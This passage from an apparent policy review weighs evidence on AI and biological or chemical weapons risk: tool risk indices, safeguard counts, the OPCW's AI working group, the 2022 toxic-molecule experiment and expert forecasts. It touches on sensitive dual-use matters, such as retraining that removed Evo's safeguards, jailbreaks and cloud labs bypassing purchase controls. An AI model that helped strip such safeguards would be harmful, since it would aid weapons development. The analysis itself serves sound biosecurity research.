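The index measures availability, but an available tool may still have safeguards. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 biological models, matching NTI's estimate. It counted filtered training data, refusals, risk evaluations and limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

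Epoch AI, which maintains that database, published a larger count in April 2026. It covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024 and uses categories adapted from the index. Of these, 3.2 per cent, or about 38 models, had documented safeguards. Over half of those were leading general-purpose LLMs, which the database also includes. Among the other models the share was 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models, so the overall figure overstates the share of specialist tools with safeguards more than twofold.

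Nearly all the LLMs with safeguards filter requests or answers during use. Of the biology-specific models with safeguards, only 6 per cent do this, while 65 per cent had safety techniques applied after training and 35 per cent were trained on filtered data. Developers reported a risk assessment before release for only 2.5 per cent of all models.

These figures probably miss some safeguards. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from published papers, and researchers manually checked the 72 most notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard. They would have caught safeguards recorded by mistake, but could have missed ones that the language model overlooked or that developers never wrote about. The count also doesn't measure whether the safeguards work, and users can undo some of them, as the retraining of Evo showed.

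A low percentage isn't alarming in itself, because many biological models have little potential for misuse and need no safeguards. The number of Red tools with effective safeguards matters more, but neither count measures it.

### Ratings that age, and assessors who disagree

A tool's rating can become outdated even if the tool doesn't change. Developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Most of the finalists were less than 18 months old when the researchers studied them, so a new assessment today would probably need a substantially different list of tools.

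The categories are also becoming outdated. When Epoch AI adapted them, it added separate categories for general-purpose biology models and two kinds of research agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes biological tools as increasingly part of automated workflows. As LLM agents learn to operate these tools, the tools in effect become more accessible, even if their developers change nothing. Zakaria similarly warned that technical complexity is not the same as safety, and that fixed categories miss the risk where technologies combine.

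RAND accepts that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive". It is developing a platform, the Risk Index Observatory, to assess new tools continuously. Software would eventually search the web for new tools, a specialised language model would screen them by reading their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that seemed most important. This should be much faster than repeating the whole study, but any exaggeration or omission in developers' descriptions will affect the screening, and experts may never see a tool that the model wrongly rejects.

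Disagreement between assessors is harder to remove by automation. If a second assessor rated the restricted version of ThermoFit one point lower on both capability and maturity, its total would fall from 9 to 7 and it would need no immediate action. Assessors could easily differ by that much when judging a tool from its published description. CLTR and RAND Europe aimed to make their method structured and repeatable, so a second team can at least follow the same steps. As a next check, two teams could score the same tools separately and publish how often they put them in the same category.

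Zakaria also recommended urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools. This is a change from CLTR's earlier view that evaluations weren't practical, but the two positions are reasonably compatible. A literature review can cover hundreds of tools with little effort, and testers can then concentrate on the 13 that seem to need testing most.

### A list that is itself sensitive

A public ranking of the most dangerous tools would save a malicious reader a lot of work. The index does not name the tools on its final list. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpreted this omission as a deliberate precaution. The planned observatory will publish general findings on a public website and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. Epoch AI likewise removed the information on safeguards from its public database and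 shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

Secrecy makes the ratings harder to correct, because scientists who think an assessor has misunderstood a tool can't object to a rating they haven't seen. Secrecy also hinders policy research. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to know which American and British rules covered the tools in the index's protein engineering category, which had the most tools needing immediate action. Without the tools' names, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch's data, which they acknowledged left out some influential models.

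The precaution still seems right for the top category, but the assessors could avoid some of its drawbacks by privately telling each developer its own rating and the reasons for it.

### When the tool is already public

The eight fully open tools in the top category cannot be recalled. Zakaria described open release as rapid and irreversible. If ThermoFit's developer took down the published model, copies would remain on other people's computers, so its availability rating should stay at 5. Developers in 24 countries produced the finalists, so no single government could control them all even before release.

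The index finds most tools through published papers, and many are already available by then. Officials can still act on a Red rating by strengthening DNA screening, preparing countermeasures or asking the developer to add protections to the next version. But the *International AI Safety Report* warned in January 2025 that there might be little anyone could do once someone announced a dangerous capability in a tool already in circulation. It called for risk assessment methods that would trigger safeguards earlier.

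RAND's planned calculator for developers comes closest to doing this. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, then receive an estimate of the risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. ThermoFit's developer could learn before release that publishing the full model would move it into the top category, and could choose restricted access instead. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. Developers would not have to use the calculator, and those who wanted a lower score could enter more favorable answers.

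## Chemical weapons experts on AI in chemistry

Chemists use AI too, mostly to propose small molecules such as drugs and to work out how to make them. Chemical weapons have their own treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using them. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an article about Swiss efforts to track the relevant science, reports that 193 states are members and four are not.

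The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to harm people, but peaceful uses of the same chemical are legal. The convention also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. A newly invented agent would be illegal as a weapon even if it weren't on the lists, but the officials who monitor factories and trade work largely from them.

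The OPCW's staff check the declarations and inspect military and industrial sites. They also oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023. The Scientific Advisory Board considers how new science might affect this work, and a temporary working group can study one subject in more depth.

### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known evidence on AI and chemical weapons came out of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on advances in chemistry and biology that might threaten security. The 2021 meeting explored how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, then tested this in an experiment. They published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

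After the scientists set the company's model to search for toxic molecules, it produced the 40,000 candidates that Kuiken described to Congress. That number mostly reflects how fast the software runs. An attacker would need only one chemical agent but would still have to make it.

The molecules' toxicity was only predicted. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested any of them, so some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a model built for medicine. The experiment provided no evidence about obtaining ingredients, making a usable quantity without being poisoned, or delivering it.

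The paper was influential partly because it gave officials a concrete case when most claims about AI and weapons were speculative. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the paper's authors briefed the White House science office, and that Lentzos hoped the work would be "a useful springboard for policy development". Hendrix's *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* reports that the authors proposed more ethical training for science and computing students and a code of conduct for industry. People also cite the experiment in arguments about biology, but it is weaker evidence there because a model that can predict whether a small molecule is poisonous may not help at all in designing a virus.

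In his blog post *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) replied that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a good objection if the attacker would be satisfied with any chemical weapon, but it is weaker if the attacker wants one that detectors, doctors and control lists do not anticipate. The OPCW's advisers were most concerned about that second possibility.

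### From the 2023 review to a working group

By 2022, the advisory board had been following the subject for a decade. In 2012 it noted the growth of chemical databases, and its 2018 review included a section on AI and related methods. In June 2022, three months after the drug-discovery paper appeared, the board held a two-day workshop on AI-assisted chemistry.

The workshop fed into the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), written for the conference at which member states review the convention. The board called AI "highly disruptive" and picked out two things to monitor: the ease and speed of designing new toxic chemicals outside the convention's schedules, and of finding ways to make them. It gave at least as much space to benefits, such as better verification and new treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons.

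The board drew on 21 meetings and workshops, with a combined attendance of 546, for its review. It removed all references to the scientific literature from the published version, though member states could ask for a version that included them. Other readers can't trace the review's claims about AI to their evidence, so the review is harder to check than a National Academies report.

The board's advice also went to governments that were bitterly divided over whether the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, which Syria and Russia denied. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that countries at the 2023 conference repeated positions that had already led the OPCW to decide matters by vote instead of consensus.

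AI was an easier subject for cooperation. In April 2024 the OPCW consulted ten outside specialists. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a civil society group, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations involved. In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to an OPCW (2025) summary, the conference highlighted the need to make AI's benefits available to every region. The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge with British support and selected four projects that might help its work.

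The working group on AI began in January 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included people from universities and the chemical and technology industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the advisory board chaired it. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the group, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai. The group heard 26 presentations over the year, 13 of them from invited experts, and agreed on its findings by consensus. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026.

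### What the working group concluded about misuse

According to the working group, anyone trying to make a chemical warfare agent has traditionally faced four barriers: the need for tacit knowledge, precursors (the chemicals used to make it), specialised equipment and supply chains. AI software for planning chemical synthesis mainly affects the first, because it can suggest a sequence of reactions and their conditions, which used to take an experienced chemist. The other three barriers are physical, and a better synthesis plan does not remove them.

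The group thought automated laboratories might also weaken those barriers. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organisations offering cloud labs, which customers control remotely. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also decides which experiment to do next. Someone who designed a chemical with AI and had a remote laboratory make it would not need to buy the ingredients or equipment themselves, so authorities who monitor those purchases would see only part of the activity.

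This is the group's most important point about risk, but it describes a possibility. Automated laboratories are still used mostly in advanced research, and a cloud lab's staff can refuse a job. The group also cites a policy review's conclusion that the safety and security problems are manageable if laboratories take precautions and keep a human accountable.

There is less evidence that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs than the group's confident summary suggests. The group relied on reviews of the technical literature and on the 2022 experiment, and one of its main sources on this question is about synthetic biology. It ran no trial like RAND's or Active Site's. The group was in a good position to propose such a trial for chemical planning, with harmless targets, but it described its "targeted exercises" only loosely.

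| Area | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Follow developments in AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | Talk to software companies and journals; develop a list of signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Digitise declarations; test AI for detecting chemicals |
| Readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; build a secure chatbot; study chemicals related to known agents |
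| Help for member states | 2 | Pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that do not |

More than half of the 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW and its members could use AI. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can't order a company to test a model or check its users. The group instead wanted the OPCW to contribute to certification standards and persuade companies to adopt safeguards. Several of these safeguards came from biology, including identity checks, filters and the tests for dangerous capabilities that Pannu and colleagues had proposed.

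The group asked the OPCW to keep a current list of companies that offer AI software for planning synthesis, with special attention to products that anyone can use without verification. Such a list would show officials whom to persuade, but it would also help someone looking for the least careful supplier, so the OPCW should treat it as discreetly as CLTR and RAND Europe treated the names of their highest-risk tools.

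The same caution applies to the recommendation that the OPCW use AI to study chemicals similar to known agents, including ones the schedules don't cover. Finding gaps in the schedules before an attacker does is sensible, but the results would be an information hazard, and the OPCW answers to 193 governments with very different records. It already has strict confidentiality rules and keeps sensitive data on computers cut off from outside networks, but it would still have to decide how much to tell its members, who would need some of the findings to close the gaps.

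### AI for inspectors and detectors

The working group's firmest proposals are about paperwork. About 90 countries submit declarations, in six languages, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, and some write by hand. Staff have to type in the information, and much of the archive exists only on paper or in poor scans.

The group proposed a system modelled on work at the International Atomic Energy Agency:

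1. Software turns each declaration into machine-readable text, translates it if necessary and preserves the original exactly as the country submitted it.
2. It extracts the relevant figures and arranges them in a standard form.
3. A member of staff checks and corrects the extracted record before approving it.
4. The approved record goes into a secure database that staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words.

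With the records in one place, staff could find discrepancies much faster. Suppose one country declares exporting 100 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to another, which declares importing only 60. The difference may come from a clerical error or a shipment that arrived in the next calendar year, but someone should check. The group advised starting with a small, closely supervised pilot, since a misread number could lead staff to wrongly accuse a government.

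The software can only compare what countries choose to declare. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria by visiting suspicious sites with the help of the Syrian authorities, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). AI may help inspectors decide where to go, but it can't replace the visits. Inspections also cost money, and in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government was still calling for the OPCW to restore 241 industry inspections.

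Detection is the other main use. Many instruments identify a chemical by comparing its signal with a library of known ones, so they may fail to identify a substance that no laboratory has measured. AI can predict the signals of chemicals that nobody has made, so analysts can add them to the library in advance. The group also recommended evaluating systems that combine different kinds of sensor. If two detectors each give a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests, for unrelated reasons, both will give one in the same test only 0.25 per cent of the time. However, requiring both to agree means missing more real releases. If each detects 90 per cent of them, the pair will agree on only 81 per cent.

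Predictions are least reliable for the chemicals the OPCW most needs them for. In 2020 members added four entries to the most tightly controlled schedule, covering nerve agents about which little public information exists. The working group hoped that AI could estimate these agents' properties from those of better-known chemicals, as a first indication of whether existing protective equipment is adequate. Someone would still have to confirm the estimates before inspectors relied on them for their safety.

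In 2023 the advisory board had proposed a more direct remedy, asking governments to share what they know about these agents, including their toxicity, either with the OPCW or in scientific publications. Bloomfield and colleagues later wanted nearly the opposite for the most sensitive data on viruses. The board had good reasons, because doctors and inspectors need the information, but anything published in a journal can also become training data. Sharing the most sensitive measurements with the OPCW alone would serve most of the same purposes.

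### The Homeland Security report

Executive Order 14110 also called for an assessment of AI and all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote the assessment. The department finished the 24-page document in April 2024 but did not publish it until June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

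The Department of Homeland Security warned that wide access to advanced AI could give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* notes that the department was also concerned about AI in combination with limits in US regulation and enforcement of biological and chemical security. The government can fix gaps in chemical security rules without settling how capable AI is.

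The department recommended more communication and guidance, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). These were mild remedies, and the department had no power to enforce them. Its report covered four kinds of weapon in 24 pages, so it could not examine any of them as closely as the National Academies or the OPCW's working group did. The OPCW's group later cited the report for the ways AI could help defenders.

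### Codes of conduct for chemists

Professional chemistry bodies have contributed mainly codes of conduct. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the field's names and standards, held a workshop with the OPCW in 2005 on teaching chemists about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Hague Ethical Guidelines and the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics followed, both well before the current concern about AI. More recently, *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, an article in IUPAC's magazine, gave AI's rapid development as one reason not to take the convention's success for granted.

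A code can help an honest chemist notice a risk they might otherwise overlook, as the drug-discovery researchers said had happened at their own company. It does nothing to stop someone who intends harm. It may also not reach programmers who build chemical AI but don't belong to a chemistry society. The OPCW's working group wanted partnerships with AI developers and journal publishers partly to reach these programmers.

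### Which biological arguments apply to chemistry

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Harm only those the chemical reaches | Some agents pass from person to person |
| Materials | Members declare scheduled chemicals and control trade in them | Many pathogens occur in nature; screening of DNA orders is uneven |
| Treaty | 193 members, with inspectors | More than 180 members, without an inspectorate |

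The most important difference is that chemicals do not reproduce. Suppose ten people are exposed to a contagious agent and each infected person infects two more. The tenth round of infection alone would reach 10,240 people if nothing intervened. A chemical would harm only the ten people exposed, and harming 1,000 would take roughly 100 times as much, delivered as effectively. The argument that production and delivery limit what AI can do is therefore stronger for chemistry than for biology.

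For the same reason, the case for concentrating on pandemics does not apply to chemical weapons. Almost every chemical weapon would fall outside the first priority under the test Pannu and colleagues proposed. Excluding them is reasonable for someone trying to prevent the worst global catastrophes, but smaller chemical attacks may be more likely. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money but no AI. Its biological attacks failed, while its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

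People have known how to make chemical weapons for more than a century, so AI would probably save an organised group time on something already possible. The uplift to novices is harder to judge. Brent and McKelvey's example of a self-taught bomb-maker is better evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones, but chemicals can kill a careless beginner.

The National Academies committee was reassured by the lack of data linking viral genes to virulence. Chemistry offers much less reassurance of this kind, because drug companies and regulators have measured the toxicity of huge numbers of molecules to protect people, and AI models have been trained on the results. Restricting this data would make medicines and workplaces less safe, and much of it is already public. Controls on who can use the most capable tools carry over from biology to chemistry better than data restrictions do,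 at least for software that companies host themselves.

A new chemical can be missing from the schedules, just as a new sequence can be missing from a DNA supplier's database, and AI-designed toxins raise this problem in both fields. Chemistry has the advantage that inspectors can visit factories and governments can add to the schedules, as they did in 2020. But those inspectors deal with states and declared industry, so stopping a small, undeclared group working in a rented building would depend on national police, chemical suppliers and any cloud lab the group tried to use.

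## How strong the evidence behind the judgments is

Governments want to know how likely AI is to contribute to a catastrophic attack, and how much a given safeguard would reduce that likelihood. No experiment can measure either directly. Most of the expert bodies studied something they could observe, such as the quality of an attack plan or the abilities of a design tool, and used judgment to infer the danger from it. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts to estimate the probability itself. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers.

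| Method and example | What it can measure | Typical error | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee consensus (National Academies) | What specialists agree the published science supports | Compromise wording hides disagreement | Months for claims about tools, years for claims about laboratory work |
| Interviews (Carter and colleagues) | Which dangers specialists find plausible | The choice of interviewees shapes the answers | One or two years |
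| Red-team study (Mouton and colleagues) | Whether AI improves attack plans | Too few teams, and a plan is not an attack | With each generation of models |
| Controlled trial (Hong and colleagues) | Whether AI helps particular people with laboratory tasks | Few successes, so wide intervals | Within a year for AI's effect, slowly for what people can do without AI |
| Capability scoring (CLTR and RAND Europe) | How tools or models compare | A high score may not mean practical help | Months |
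| Literature review (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*) | What the published studies support together | It inherits the flaws of those studies | Partly out of date on publication |
| Classified briefing (NSCEB) | What known groups want and can do | Outsiders can't check it, and unknown groups are missing | When groups or their plans change |
| Structured forecasting (Williams and colleagues) | How large informed people think the risk is | Rare events give forecasters little feedback | Months, if the forecast depends on what AI can do |

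Only the red-team study and the controlled trial compared people who had AI with similar people who didn't, so only they can show that AI caused a difference in results. But nobody can ethically run a trial of releasing a pathogen, so judgments about the last stages of an attack will always rest on weaker methods.

Companies and forecasters both rely on capability scores, which are quick to produce. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The test's creators, writing in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, called it a reasonable proxy for useful ability because many of the questions came from problems that experts had met in their own work and were hard to answer with a web search. Anthropic has argued that a quiz isn't enough and that evaluations should involve real people. The Active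 Site trial supports Anthropic's view.

Consensus findings tend to lose their qualifications when people repeat them. The 2025 National Academies committee wrote that existing tools may be able to model some features related to virulence. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* that significantly enhancing a pathogen's virulence "remains far beyond AI's current capabilities". The two statements are compatible, but the second is much more reassuring.

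A literature review can make a small body of evidence look larger than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* based its main conclusion about chatbots on four studies. One had no internet-only comparison, and another came from a developer that didn't publish its sample size. The review also cited a January 2024 statement by the congressional commission that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk, but the commission had run no experiment, so its statement only added another opinion.

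### The forecasting study

According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute carried out its survey between December 2024 and February 2025. The panel was made up of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, states that 59 per cent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Williams and colleagues asked the panel how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked again under 13 assumptions about what LLMs could do.

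The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

The researchers tested safeguards against a different assumption, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median risk was then 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their most capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. TIME left out the 1.25 per cent figure, so its readers could easily conclude that the experts expected safeguards to cut the risk from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent.

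Yearly risks this small are easier to picture over a decade. If the chance of such an epidemic in any one year is *p*, the chance of a year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches top virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
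| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years, but the panel forecast the risk only for 2028. Defences and AI might both improve in that time, so the last column shows the scale of the numbers and is not a forecast.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey of 77 forecasters in which the median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more. Over ten years, those risks would compound to 0.05 per cent and 9.6 per cent. Averaging the forecasts instead of taking the median could give a noticeably higher number, because a few high answers pull an average up. Both medians cover accidents as well as attacks,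 so some of the baseline risk does not come from terrorism.

An earlier forecasting tournament produced a similar split. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters gave a 0.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2030. Domain experts gave 1.22 per cent, but there were only 14 of them.

### Whether the fivefold increase has already happened

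Most of the 2025 panel didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. TIME combined the two results and wrote in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

The follow-up survey is a reason to doubt this. Active Site approached the institute about it in August 2025, four months after the o3 result, and the respondents still gave a median of 0.3 per cent. If forecasters believed that passing the VCT multiplied the risk by five, their answers should have been closer to 1.5 per cent. It was a different panel, and some members may not have known about o3 or may have been counting on safeguards. But people may also react more strongly to a dramatic result when they imagine it than after it happens. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original panel again,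 which would be the best way to find out whether they do.

Until then, the 1.5 per cent figure is better evidence of what experts feared in early 2025 than of the current risk.

### Few attacks to learn from

Someone who forecasts biological catastrophes may never find out whether a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent was a good estimate. If the true risk were 0.3 per cent, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would be 86 per cent. If the risk were 1.5 per cent, the chance would still be 47 per cent. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly.

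An accidental release may have caused a pandemic in the last fifty years. GovAI lists the 1977 flu as a possible case, and scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

Past forecasts in this field also give little reason for confidence. GovAI cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That category is so broad that a small chemical attack might count. GovAI also notes that specialists using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

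One way around the problem is to break the risk into parts for which some data exist, as Luca Righetti did in GovAI's six-parameter model. He considered only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers produce satisfactory plans. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work put the increase at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

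Even with the estimate divided into parts, Righetti's 90 per cent range for the starting figure runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a seventyfold spread. The division does make the uncertainty easier to argue about, because a critic can change one assumption in the online version of the model and see how much the answer changes.

Forecasters can also practise on questions that resolve sooner. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the LLM group to finish the three central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a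 reason not to assume that the people who know the most virology are the best judges of what novices can do.

These errors were the opposite of the 2025 panel's. Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Correcting only the underestimate would make the risk look too high.

Learning the trial's results had a modest effect on the respondents' view of the overall danger. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasts also moved closer together, perhaps because the evidence had settled some disagreements. But respondents had also seen one another's answers, and may have moved towards the group's view, as people often do.

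### The same experts and the same funders

Righetti's estimates look broadly similar to the forecasting panel's. That would be more reassuring if the two projects were independent, but he also co-wrote the forecasting study, and his model draws on data from a forecasting survey. His acknowledgements include Roger Brent, who wrote RAND's more alarming paper; Cassidy Nelson of CLTR; Alex Kleinman, who co-wrote the Active Site trial; and Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who also reviewed the report. Williams's other co-authors on the forecasting study include Emily Soice, whose 2023 classroom exercise helped start the debate, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, which created the virology test.

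A few organisations also recur across the experiments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in all three early chatbot studies that included an internet comparison. SecureBio has since played a similar role. It created the VCT, tested o3 on it, worked with Scale AI on the trial of computer-based tasks, and helped reanalyse the Active Site results. If SecureBio is wrong about which skills matter, several apparently separate findings could share the mistake.

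Much of the money also comes from one source. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats pandemics as a priority, recommended a $14 million gift that RAND's president assigned to biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is on Open Philanthropy's list of biosecurity grants. Open Philanthropy has also paid for policy fellowships, and it placed one fellow who had previously worked at the National Academies at the Johns Hopkins centre.

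Critics have focused more on a related programme, Horizon, whose fellows work in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, including RAND. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Open Philanthropy told Politico that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" and that Horizon is a separate entity.

None of this shows that a funder paid for a particular conclusion. RAND published a null result in 2024 and an argument for serious concern in 2025. The sceptics have interests too. Employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, which build language models and would have to pay for stricter testing, co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. A panel that excluded everyone with ties to the field would also lose most of the people who understand it.

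Funders probably have more influence over which questions are studied than over the answers. Those who worry about pandemics will tend to pay for studies of pandemics, while toxins and chemical weapons get less attention. The best protection against funders' influence is for researchers with different funders to repeat the important studies.

Government clients also take part in the experts' discussions. Staff from the congressional commission and two congressional offices attended a workshop where participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Such meetings help officials understand the subject, but the officials' later agreement with the experts is not independent confirmation.

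### Methods that outsiders can't inspect

Some of the information needed to check these studies could also help an attacker. The earlier forecasting tournament collected predictions about catastrophic pathogens without written reasons, because its organisers feared that explanations would create information hazards, so nobody can look up why the experts and superforecasters differed fivefold. CLTR and RAND Europe withheld the names of their highest-risk tools for similar reasons, and the congressional commission put part of its evidence in a classified annex.

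Researchers have good reason to keep some test details private, but not as many as they sometimes suggest. Sample sizes and confidence intervals do not help anyone make a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* criticized Anthropic for reporting "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or full statistical results. Anthropic could have published those figures and still kept the test questions private.

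GovAI's report shows how much can be made public. It gives a number for every parameter, includes the reviewers' competing estimates, and went through double-blind peer review. A few outside reviewers could inspect material that really is dangerous in confidence, as reviewers already do with National Academies reports before publication, and then publish their opinion of the method.

### Results that arrive late

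The forecasting panel finished answering in February 2025, and the study came out in July. The o3 result arrived in between, so one of the study's central hypotheticals had come true before publication. RAND's chatbot test and the Active Site trial took about as long to appear. Delays of five or six months are short by academic standards, but AI companies can release a new generation of models in that time.

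Some of the evidence remains useful after the models are outdated. Fewer than 7 per cent of novices completed the three tasks with only the internet. This result is about people and laboratories, so a later team can use it as a rough benchmark if it recruits similar people.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how their estimates of the yearly risk would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 5 per cent with the internet alone. The median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent of the LLM group to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Whoever repeats the trial can compare the result with these answers immediately.

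NTI's regular surveys of AI and biology are another partial remedy. Teran describes one that highlights the combination of LLMs with biological tools and the growth of automated laboratories. Such surveys can help an expert body notice when an old conclusion needs review, but they can't replace experiments.

### What a better assessment would need

The most obvious need is a larger trial with current models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, it would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited. Easier tasks would produce more successes and need fewer people, but the results would be less informative about serious misuse.

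Trials should also include trained biologists, since those so far have mostly tested novices. RAND's test of LLM agents partly fills this gap, but it measured the agents' performance, not what a skilled person could do with them.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommended that researchers study the whole chain from information to physical harm instead of AI's abilities alone. GovAI has since provided a way to connect the stages, and Parry and colleagues have provided forecasts that link one stage to the overall risk. These efforts lack good data on intent. Righetti's model depends heavily on the share of capable people who would try to cause an epidemic in a given year, which he put at well under one in a million. Laboratory trials can't measure that share, but intelligence agencies may know more about it. In a joint assessment, the agencies could supply a range for intent and outside scientists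 could publish the rest of the calculation, so that each group would contribute its strongest evidence.

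## Where the reports agree and where they diverge

The table compares the bodies' answers to six questions. A dash marks a question that a body did not address in any detail.

| Body | Chatbots now | Biological tools now | Most worrying actor | Physical bottlenecks | Preferred safeguard | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI, 2023 | Can introduce novices to known agents | May produce new designs, not yet reliably | No single one | Still a barrier to novices | Layers of controls, from models to DNA orders | Managed access for risky tools |
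| RAND, 2024 | No measurable effect on attack plans | – | Non-state groups | A further obstacle after planning | – | – |
| CNAS, 2024 | Marginal, but may soon rise | Marginal, but potentially very large | Terrorists first, states later | Main protection against terrorists | Model tests; checks by DNA suppliers and cloud labs | Licences for a few tools if they become catastrophic |
| Johns Hopkins, 2024–2026 | – | One capability on its list fully achieved | Anyone who could start a pandemic, even by accident | – | Tests before release; limits on the riskiest data | Most data open, a little restricted |
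| National Academies, 2025 | – | Can redesign toxins, not design pandemic viruses | – | A major barrier | Watching data and models for warning signs | Favours public data |
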